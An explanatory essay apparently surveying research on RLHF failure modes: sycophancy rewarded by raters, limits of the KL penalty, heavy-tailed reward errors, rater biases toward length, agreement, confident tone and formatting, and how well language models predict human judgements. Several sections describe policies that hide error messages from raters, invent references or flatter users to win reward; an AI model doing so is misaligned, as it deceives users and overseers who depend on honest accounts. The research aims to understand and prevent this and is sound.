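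Very weak training pressure can make agreement rarer even when raters prefer it most of the time. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the rest are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs overall, but the heavy losses pull its mean reward slightly below that of corrections, so very weak pressure reduces it. The raters' dislike of fawning gives little protection, though, because training can drop the fawning answers and keep the tactful ones. At $\beta = 1$, a model that began by agreeing 20% of the time ends up agreeing about 25% of the time.

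Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the gap will be larger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it.

### Cancelling the advantage

If training raises agreement because agreement earns extra reward, a developer could subtract the extra reward. Shapira and colleagues asked which policy stays closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum without agreeing with false beliefs more often than the starting model does. They show that there is exactly one, and that a developer reaches it by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer to such a prompt:

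$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the two-class example this equals $\Delta$, so the penalty removes exactly the raters' unearned bonus. The rest of the reward is unchanged, so the policy can still learn to write more clearly or follow instructions.

This correction would be harder to use than to derive. The developer needs to know which prompts contain false beliefs, and needs a detector that recognises agreement even when an answer only implies it. Training would then tend to exploit the detector's mistakes, much as it now tends to exploit the raters' mistakes. A separate penalty for each prompt would also take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues describe a version with one penalty for all prompts. They didn't try either version in training, although they point to earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement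 signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The correction also only stops agreement from rising, so a model that flatters its users before training will continue to do so at the same rate.

### Testing the predicted direction

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such a gap, using factual questions to which they added a user's doubt or mistaken guess. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

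On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. Corrections scored higher on average on most prompts, but training would still push a model towards repeating the user's error on a large minority of them.

They next used best-of-N to select among answers from a different model, one that developers had finetuned on example answers but not yet trained for reward. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward tilted towards agreement and less sycophantic on the others. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic over the whole set of prompts.

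The best-of-N result is less surprising than it looks, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. It does show that a tilt measured on answers written under instructions carried over to answers another model gave without such instructions. The 30–40% figure is also somewhat uncertain, because some of the tilt may reflect style. Answers written under instructions to be supportive may be warmer or more assertive as well as more agreeable, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or emotional tone.

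### Behaviour the starting model can't rule out

The calculation so far takes the base model's probabilities as given and assumes the model is safely unlikely to do anything people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) challenge the second assumption in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. A base model only approximates the people whose text it learned from. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor doesn't know enough to rule out actions those people would never take, so it gives those actions some probability, which reward training can increase.

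Part of the problem is that KL divergence isn't symmetric. Pretraining pushes the model to give reasonable probability to whatever people do, and the KL penalty keeps the policy to actions that have reasonable probability under the model. Neither implies that people are reasonably likely to do what the policy does. If people never take some action and the model gives it a 1% chance, a policy that also takes it 1% of the time incurs no penalty for doing so, although its divergence from people's behavior is infinite.

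Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Any hypothesis about how people behave has a variant in which they behave the same way until event E happens, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. If E has never happened, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, and the variant gets less weight only because it is longer. If the change takes 20 extra bits to write, the variant keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight. A policy can therefore wait for E and then switch to behaviour that earns near-maximal reward, with a total KL divergence from the predictor of roughly 20 bits, or 14 nats. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

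Real language models aren't ideal predictors, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the openly available model Mixtral. They trained a policy to write a teacher's lines in a chat while the base model wrote the student's, and rewarded the policy when an automatic classifier judged the student's replies positive. They first tried a fixed KL penalty for each token, but couldn't find a setting that worked. Either the policy found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the policy learned nothing. They then set a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats on the total KL divergence in each conversation.

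With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored the empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5, which was evidently better than risking a negative reply. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty exchanges. With 10 nats, it produced empty exchanges only some of the time. An automated judge, GPT-3.5, preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the 20-nat policy 89% of the time, and to those of the 10-nat policy 85% of the time.

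Most of the divergence from the base model came at the start. Once a transcript contains several silent turns, the base model assigns a high probability to more silence, so continuing adds almost no divergence. Longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence therefore had at least as large a share of silent turns as short ones. The total matters more than the average per token, and an answer that looks very strange as a whole may need only one unlikely step followed by many likely ones. Inventing references could work similarly, since a text with one reference usually has more.

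This experiment had no human raters, and silence is a poor model of persuading someone. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't directly confirm their theory, because it doesn't show that the highest-reward behaviour is generally simple. But it weakens the idea that a modest KL divergence keeps a policy within the range of what people do.

The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic starting model. It would give each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that is still plausible, and the leftover probability would be its chance of asking a person for help. Staying close to such a model really would imply staying close to the people it imitates. No one knows how to build a practical version for language models. Such a model would also do nothing about flattery or fake references, because the people it imitates produce both.

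### Extreme errors in the reward

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found another way for a policy to get a very high reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model. They write the reward as true quality plus an error and ask how often very large errors occur. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding some level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises, so extreme values are rare but not astronomically so.

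Suppose the probability that a base model's answer has a reward error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10 points and diverges from the base model by about 0.15 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers, it gains the same 10 points with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Because this pattern continues without limit for larger and rarer errors, a policy can have an enormous average reward and almost no divergence while its answers are no better than the base model's.

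If the chance of a large error falls exponentially, as $e^{-t}$, the trick fails. Producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of answers would require diverging from the base model by about 10 nats, and aiming for larger errors wouldn't reduce that divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if such *light-tailed* errors are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit.

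They tested two public reward models on random text, and one of them on answers from a Llama chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the base model and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, but it gave no sign that this kind of failure is imminent.

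Heavy tails matter more for errors in the reward model than for biases in the raters. A rater who scores answers from 1 to 7 can be wrong by at most six points, while many reward models have no fixed maximum score. For rater bias, the important condition is that the error is independent of the answer's quality, and this fails almost by definition. For example, invented references raise an answer's rating and lower its quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why experiments find that quality falls when training optimizes too hard for a reward model's score, even though the errors look light-tailed. They also conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

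### Raters who see only part of what happened

Both of these results concern how far a policy can move. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the direction in which training for reward moves it when raters can't see everything. The paper's example is an assistant that installs software. If the installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message on the screen or redirect it somewhere the user won't look. A rater who sees no error has to guess whether the installation worked.

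Lang and colleagues model a rater who forms a belief about what happened from what they saw and prefers the outcome that seems better under that belief. If comparisons are unlimited and observations follow a fixed rule, ordinary RLHF learns the value that the rater *believes* each outcome has. Suppose the rater assumes that a clean screen means success 80% of the time, and success is worth 1 point. A hidden failure then earns 0.8 points and a visible one earns nothing, even though both leave the user's computer in the same state.

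Their main theorem is that any policy that is best by the rater's estimate but not actually best does at least one of two things. Under *deceptive inflation*, it makes the rater overestimate the result more than the truly best policy would, for example by hiding the error. Under *overjustification*, it gives up some actual performance to correct a rater's underestimate. Scott Emmons, a co-author, illustrated overjustification to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* with a child who carries a broom through the living room, out of his way and in front of the television, so that his parents will see him cleaning.

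Emmons also explained that the definition deliberately leaves out what goes on inside the system. A policy that learns by trial and error to hide failures counts as deceptive whether or not it represents the rater's beliefs. The theorem therefore applies even if the behavior comes from selection alone.

The result holds even when raters are careful. The modeled rater is in one respect better than a real one, because their choices follow their beliefs about value in a regular way, but they don't know how the policy behaves. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaved, and how its actions affected the world, would estimate its value correctly even without seeing the outcome. A rater who knew that a chatbot invented half its references would stop being impressed by them. Human raters can learn this to some extent, but a fixed reward model keeps rewarding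 references at the old rate while the policy produces more of them.

### Where training departs from the formula

The exact solution assumes that training can set the probability of every answer to every prompt separately and always reaches the optimum. In practice, an algorithm adjusts one network's shared parameters using the answers it samples. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per answer has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 samples, so training may never find it, however high its reward. Limited sampling therefore protects against rare exploits more than the formula implies, but it offers little protection against an exploit with a 5% chance per answer, which should appear about three times in 64 answers. Studies that sample many answers from a base model to see what it can already do give some idea of which exploits training could find.

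Shared parameters can also make matters worse. If inventing references raises reward on medical questions, where the starting model does it fairly often, training may also make the model invent references on questions where it hardly ever did so before. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't account for this spread.

Developers may also train in several rounds, each starting from the last policy and measuring divergence from it, in which case the exponents add up. Two rounds at $\beta\Delta = 3$ would take the 5% exploit to 51% and then to about 96%, even though each round stayed close to its own starting point. Some developers also adjust the strength of the penalty during training to keep the divergence near a target, so $\beta$ isn't constant. Korbak and colleagues note that average reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence,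 which their Bayesian account doesn't yet explain.

The formula also can't distinguish selection from rater modelling. Both could produce the same probabilities on every training prompt, and the formula makes no prediction for prompts outside training.

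## What rating data show about raters' regular errors

The formulas take the raters' bias as given. Researchers have looked for this bias in public collections of human comparisons, usually by picking a feature such as length and checking how often raters prefer the answer with more of it. Their results are also evidence about Yudkowsky's claim that raters' errors are regular and easy to describe.

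Such counts don't always measure rater bias. A longer answer may win because it is more useful, in which case preferring it isn't a bias. Many studies also measure a reward model's scores instead of people's choices. In the earlier notation, rater bias is $h - q$, but any usefulness that length adds is part of $q$, and the reward model's own errors are part of $\hat r - h$.

### Length

The simplest rule for predicting which answer raters prefer is to pick the longer one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests this rule on three datasets. It is right 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, which has about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to questions. It is right 59.6% of the time in a collection from the programming forum Stack Exchange, where the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. Its accuracy is highest on RLCD, at 63.1%, but no person chose the winners in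 that dataset; a language model wrote the better and worse answers under different instructions.

People modestly prefer longer answers, but length was much more strongly tied to the reward models' scores. Among eight answers to the same WebGPT question, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues trained a policy on those scores, its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. By comparing answers of similar length, they found that 98% of the gain in reward came from writing more.

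They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length and peaked at a chosen target. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat its starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for ordinary training. On the other two datasets, the length formula did slightly better than the real reward model (59% to 58%, and 64% to 63%).

The judges in this test were language models imitating human raters, and they may like long answers too, but that can't fully explain the length-trained policy's wins. Taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer WebGPT answers than the policy wrote, yet those answers won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped, because padding and repetition would take the policy far from its starting model, whereas adding description would lengthen answers with less penalty. Without the penalty,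 the win rate on WebGPT fell from 56% to 53%.

To find out why the reward model favored longer answers, researchers discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On the Stack Exchange data, this removed the correlation between length and score. A policy trained on the new scores wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy, and judges preferred its answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data predicted raters' choices only 52.6% of the time, so it had learned little from those choices once length was balanced.

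Singhal and colleagues got clearer evidence of whose error this is when they added artificial comparisons in which an answer to the question asked beats an answer to a different question. On WebGPT, the correlation between the reward model's scores and answer length fell from 0.72 to 0.35, while its accuracy at predicting the raters' choices went from 61.5% to 62.5%. Since the model could predict the raters equally well with half the correlation, much of its original dependence on length did not come from them.

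None of these tests establishes that the raters' own tilt towards length is a mistake. Longer answers often do contain more.

### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic collected. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and support from references. A logistic regression then predicted the raters' choices from all 23 features together. It uses the same formula as a reward model, but with a weighted sum of features, $\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, in place of the difference in scores.

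Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The weight of that feature is $\alpha_i$. No feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points when the others were equal. But an answer that leads on five features, each worth 6 points on its own, would win about 77% of the time.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred. It stayed near the top when Sharma and colleagues left out a sixth of the data at a time or hid one of the other features, although an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some of these checks. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being preferred.

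Matching a user's preferences is often appropriate. A vegetarian who asks for a recipe, for example, should get a vegetarian one. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The model's judgment of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test items.

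They applied it to HH-RLHF, to Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers, and to Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
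|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account in which raters teach models to flatter, because the preference for agreement is small and often largest where agreement is appropriate. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, where the widest gap in the table is for invalid claims about moral or personal matters. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that the gap would be larger when raters judge replies to their own messages, as Arena voters do. The Arena result is consistent with that conjecture, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

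Rewarding a model for agreeing with valid claims could still cause problems later. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if a dataset contains many such claims, the model may learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

Sharma and colleagues also tested raters on questions with known answers. For each of 266 misconceptions, they paired a correction that explained the error with a persuasive answer that endorsed it, chosen as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Raters who preferred the false answer probably didn't know the right one and found the false one convincing. They are unlikely to have wanted their own views confirmed, because they weren't the users who had stated the misconception.

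The reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic trained partly on human comparisons, made similar mistakes. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. It also scored false answers above unexplained corrections 95% of the time, but the false answers' detail may have contributed as much to that result as their agreement with the user.

### Assertive tone

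In a regression, an apparent preference for a certain tone may really be a preference for something that accompanies it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) addressed this problem in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by generating answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then having people rate the answers and mark the errors in them. People preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted which errors they reported. In their overall preference scores, they gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency.

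The effect on error marking is the more serious finding because it could also bias separate accuracy scores. A developer who suspects that a single overall rating rewards style might ask raters to score accuracy separately, but if a confident tone changes how many errors they notice, that score has the same bias. The design has a limitation, though, because telling a model to write more assertively can change what it claims as well as how it sounds.

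### Formatting, and features nobody chose in advance

All these studies tested for biases chosen in advance, so they could find only what someone had thought of. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) derived the list from the data instead. They converted each answer to an embedding, a series of numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rebuilds its input from a few active features at a time, to describe each difference with about four features out of 32. GPT-5 wrote a short description of each feature, and a regression estimated each feature's effect on the raters' choices with answer length held constant.

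Across seven datasets, the method found some large effects. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the win rate by 14 points. On Reddit, giving a definitive, unqualified answer raised it by 8. *Dataset Featurization* (2025), which used another automated method, also found that clear, distinct sections were among the strongest positive predictors of choices in HH-RLHF.

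Movva and colleagues tested whether such features were more than artefacts by comparing them with explanations that some Community Alignment raters had written. For 60% of the explanations, at least one of the four active features matched, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

Formatting affects votes on Chatbot Arena enough that its operators introduced a style adjustment for the leaderboard. The ranking estimates each model's strength from the votes, much as a reward model learns scores from comparisons. The adjustment adds the two answers' differences in length and formatting to the same regression, so that a model gets less credit for wins its style would explain. But it doesn't distinguish formatting that helps the reader from formatting that is only decorative. A model that uses a numbered list to make instructions easier to follow loses credit along with one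 that puts headings on a two-line reply.

Most of the preferences that Movva and colleagues found reflect taste rather than error. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, and they note that text embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Community Alignment raters marked down answers that emphasised sustainability by 34 points, but nobody can call that a mistake without knowing what the raters wanted. Tastes also conflict between groups, since Reddit users like jokes and slang while raters in the HH-RLHF and PRISM datasets don't. A model that had learned only how people in general judge answers would mispredict one group or the other.

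Movva and colleagues don't claim that any of these features causes people's choices, but they add that a model can learn a feature whether or not it is causal. If raters like thorough answers and thorough answers tend to have headings, a reward model may learn to reward headings even in answers that aren't thorough. The policy can then get more reward by adding headings without being thorough.

### Separating the reward model's errors from the raters'

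Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared a public reward model before and after it trained on HH-RLHF. The earlier version had already trained on other comparison data. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label the answers in all 160,800 pairs for 19 features, and a regression to estimate how many points of reward each feature was worth.

Training on the HH-RLHF ratings changed the model's reward for harmlessness from −0.85 points to +2.09, on a scale running from roughly −8.5 to 6.2, and reduced its reward for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The model already rewarded eloquence before this training, so someone who examined only the finished model might wrongly blame the raters for that preference.

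After training, the model still disagreed with the raters on 26% of pairs. On pairs where the model had disagreed with the raters both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters only 34% of the time. The raters may have been wrong in many of those cases, or the two models may share a flaw. Many pairs were also nearly tied. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of them.

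Revel and colleagues then had another model rewrite a sample of answers to change their tone but keep their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. If the preferred answer sounded less positive after the rewrite, the odds that the reward model would switch to the answer the raters had rejected rose by 13%. No one asked people to judge the rewritten pairs, though, so human raters might have switched as well.

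A reward model's internal features can suggest more specific biases that its raters may have. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Internal features for web addresses and for "I don't know" lowered the model's score, while features for thanks and for conceding that the user is right raised it. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement about the capital of France increased the reward. Switching off the relevant features usually reduced such effects but seldom eliminated them.

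The small reward model's blanket penalty on web addresses and its penalty on "I don't know" exaggerated patterns in the human ratings. A commenter on the post checked the human choices and found 1,139 training pairs in which only one of the two answers contained a secure web address. Raters had rejected that answer in 940 of them, or 83%. In another count, of 395 pairs in which only one answer contained "I don't know", raters had rejected that answer in 58%.

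In HH-RLHF, answers with links usually lost, which is some evidence against the supplement example, in which invented references impress the raters. Perhaps the links were broken or made up and the raters noticed, since clicking a link takes a second and finding a journal article takes several minutes. The string count doesn't show whether this happened, or how raters respond to a citation without a link.

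### Changes in the raters themselves

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that bias may depend on the raters' condition as well as on the answers. Someone who has spent weeks labelling disturbing material may start to prefer warmer, more immediately comforting replies. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same way.

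Writing $s$ for a rater's state, a reward model would learn from the average over the states in which people happened to work:

$$\bar p(A \text{ beats } B) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[p_s(A \text{ beats } B)\big]$$

States that vary independently around a normal condition only add noise, while persistent strain that pushes judgements one way acts as a shared bias.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's proposal has no data yet. It sets out five testable predictions, an audit procedure and a plan for a pilot study. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that there is less about people who compare chatbot answers. Testing the idea would require records that public datasets usually lack, such as what a rater had seen earlier and how long they had been working.

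This kind of bias would be harder for a base model to predict, because nothing in the prompt or the answer reveals the rater's state. A reward model could still learn it, since the bias would look like any other steady preference for comforting answers.

### How much of raters' choices short rules predict

A reward model trained on the same comparisons is a convenient benchmark for how predictable raters are. The last column shows the simpler rules' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

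| Data | Rule or features | Rules | Reward model | Share of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (Singhal and colleagues) | longer answer wins | 55.7% correct | 61.5% correct | about 50% |
| Stack Exchange (Singhal and colleagues) | longer answer wins | 59.6% correct | 70% correct | about 48% |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness (Sharma and colleagues) | 23 features | 71.3% correct | about 72% correct | about 97% |
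| Seven datasets (Movva and colleagues) | up to 32 features each | AUC 0.672 | AUC 0.766 | 67% on average |

(AUC measures prediction on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.) The accuracy in the third row comes from only 1,000 comparisons, so its difference from the reward model's accuracy is well within sampling error. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier paper on the method used in the last row, found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the signal in each of six datasets.

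These are high shares for such short lists, and they support the claim that raters' *choices* can be described briefly. Some of the rules are short only for a reader who already understands them. "Prefer the more informative answer" is five words, but applying it required GPT-4. The argument about easily learned errors assumed this, since it considered how hard a rule is to learn for a model that already has the concepts.

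The individual descriptions are less reliable than the totals. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that the features Movva and colleagues found were difficult to reproduce with every embedding model and setting tried. Features overlap, so several short lists may predict the same choices about equally well. An auditor who corrected for one list could miss a bias that appears only on another.

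There is less evidence about raters' *errors*, because most of the features that predict their choices are either partly legitimate reasons to prefer an answer or matters of taste. The best evidence for bias comes from the tests with known misconceptions and from the experiment in which Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of answers. Neither measures how often raters make errors in ordinary comparisons or how many of those errors a short rule would predict.

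Even a predictor that uses all 23 features mispredicts nearly 29% of the HH-RLHF choices. Some of that error must be noise, since many pairs are nearly identical, but measuring how much would require repeated ratings of the same pairs. Another part may follow regular patterns that features of style don't capture. For example, whether a rater catches a false claim about a supplement depends on what the rater knows, which is hard to infer from the answer's length, tone and layout.

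## How well pretrained models predict human judgements

A base model is trained on a great deal of text about what people know and what they get wrong, so it might predict rater mistakes that style features miss. Researchers have often tested how well language models predict people, mostly to find out whether simulated participants could replace real ones. Most of the models they tested had already gone through RLHF. That mattered little for their purpose, but it makes the results harder to interpret here, since a model trained on ratings may predict people well because of those ratings. Only results from base models directly support the claim that pretraining on text is enough to predict human judgements.

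### Forecasting experiments on people

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Such an experiment might show a message to one group and not to another, then ask both groups the same question. The treatment effect is the difference between their average answers. The researchers had GPT-4 play many imaginary participants with different profiles, and computed the effects from its answers in the same way.

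Across 476 effects, GPT-4's predictions correlated with the real results at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Some of the published results might have been in GPT-4's training data, so the researchers also checked unpublished studies that couldn't have been. The correlation for those studies was 0.90, so memorization doesn't explain the result.

A high correlation means GPT-4 got the relative sizes of the effects about right, but the absolute sizes can still be wrong. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that in the version later published in *Nature*, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* reports that human forecasters also overestimated the effects, and that GPT-4 was much less accurate on a separate set of 15 large studies.

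To exploit a rater, a policy mostly needs to predict how the rater will rank answers. It can choose the more impressive of two answers without knowing how much more impressive it is. The size of the difference matters more when raters sometimes catch a deception. In Steinhardt's example, a lie had to succeed at least 91% of the time to match the average reward for honesty, so a policy that overestimated its chances would sometimes lie when honesty would have earned more reward.

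One part of the *Nature* study, which comes closer to exploitation, tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone pick the most effective ones from a list.

Models vary a lot in how well they predict human judgements. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, those of 119 human experts at 0.87, and GPT-3.5's at only 0.07. GPT-3.5 also wrote fluent text, so fluency alone is not enough to make a model good at these forecasts.

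Predictions also get worse when an effect depends on who the person is. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. If a confident tone raises ratings overall, that is a main effect, but if it raises them only among people who don't know the subject, that is an interaction. Many ways of fooling a rater are interactions, such as inventing references, which works only on raters who don't check them.

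Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested predictions of behaviour in real settings rather than survey answers, and reached about 78% accuracy over 276 experiments. This is encouraging, but 78% is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate a simple guess would be.

The forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 show that a language model can predict average human responses it has never seen. OpenAI trained both models on human ratings before releasing them, so the forecasts can't show how much of this ability came from text prediction.

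### Centaur and the base model behind it

One large study, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), does report results for a base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers finetuned it on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 participants made more than 10 million choices, and called the result Centaur. The finetuning left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number.

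Their main test used participants whose choices Centaur had not been trained on. For each choice, a model received the instructions and everything the participant had done so far, and assigned a probability to each possible next response. The table converts the reported losses into the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model assigned to the choices people made. The cognitive models are formulas that psychologists designed for particular tasks.

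| Test | Llama, no finetuning | Cognitive model | Centaur | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, all experiments | 56% | 57% | 64% | varies |
| Familiar two-choice task, new story | 53% | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| Three-choice task, new structure | 54% | 38% | 66% | 33% |

The Llama column is the relevant one for raters. Without any training on these experiments, the base model predicted new participants almost as well as the specialised formulas, which the researchers had fitted to other people's choices, but in the second row it barely beat chance. Centaur consistently predicted people well on six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games, while models without the finetuning did so inconsistently.

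Llama's prompt also included the participant's earlier choices, so in a long session the model could pick up that person's habits. A policy normally lacks this information, as when a chatbot answers an unknown rater's first question. Reward training instead provides information about raters through thousands of scored answers. Centaur's improvement over Llama suggests how much such data can help, but Centaur was trained on more than 10 million choices, far more than the preference datasets discussed so far contain.

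In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, proposed that people counted the positive ratings and followed the most reliable expert if there was a tie. This rule fitted people's choices better than any of the three strategies in the original study. Binz and colleagues then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the rule didn't, and found that people sometimes followed the more reliable expert against the majority. A weighted mix of the two habits fitted about as well as Centaur. So models can help find short descriptions of how people judge, although DeepSeek-R1 wasn't a base model and had people's choices to work from.

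The group's preprint, *Centaur* (2024), tested whether Llama had memorised the data. When a model recites a memorised passage, it quickly starts to assign very high probability to each next word. The preprint measured how quickly this happened in every experiment and found no sign of memorisation. But the test used only the text up to the first human choice, so it covers the instructions better than the results. Llama's training data may well include papers that describe what people usually do in these tasks.

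Critics have mostly attacked the larger claim that Centaur is a model of the human mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that similar outputs don't establish similar thinking. In tests by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. These objections matter less for exploitation than for psychology, because a policy can use a correct prediction of what a rater will like even if it reaches the prediction in an inhuman way.

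A more relevant criticism comes from a test by two researchers, Ding and Liu, described in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking*. They replaced the multiple-choice questions with the instruction "Please choose option A," but Centaur kept choosing the answers that had been correct in the original tasks. Ding compared it to an overprepared student who has learned tricks for guessing the answers. *Centaur: A model without a theory* similarly reports wildly implausible behaviour in response to simple changes and absurd instructions. A predictor that relies on such tricks could be accurate on familiar material but fail on the new kinds of answer that training for reward tends to produce. But Centaur is a finetuned version of Llama, so the fault may come from the finetuning and not from Llama itself.

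### Average raters and individual ones

These forecasts are more accurate for groups than for individuals. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote personality questionnaires and estimated the average answer to each question on a five-point scale. GPT-4 couldn't have memorised the answers, because the 600 participants filled in the questionnaires after it made its estimates. The estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for questions based on a psychiatric manual and 0.85 for questions based on an astrology textbook. The researchers cautioned that predicting averages doesn't show that the questionnaire measures differences between individuals.

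Attempts to simulate particular people have gone less well. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which "digital twins", AI agents modelled on specific individuals, did not yet reproduce those individuals' views. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes simulated participants in general as sometimes close to real ones but unreliable. Bickley reports that GPT-4's forecasts were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples than for others.

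Binz and colleagues simulated participants with Centaur in a learning task where some people repeat whatever was rewarded last time, others plan ahead, and others do a bit of both. The simulated participants showed the same range of strategies. The evidence that Centaur can predict which strategy a given person will use is weaker, and Psych-101 mostly lacks details such as age or personality that might help.

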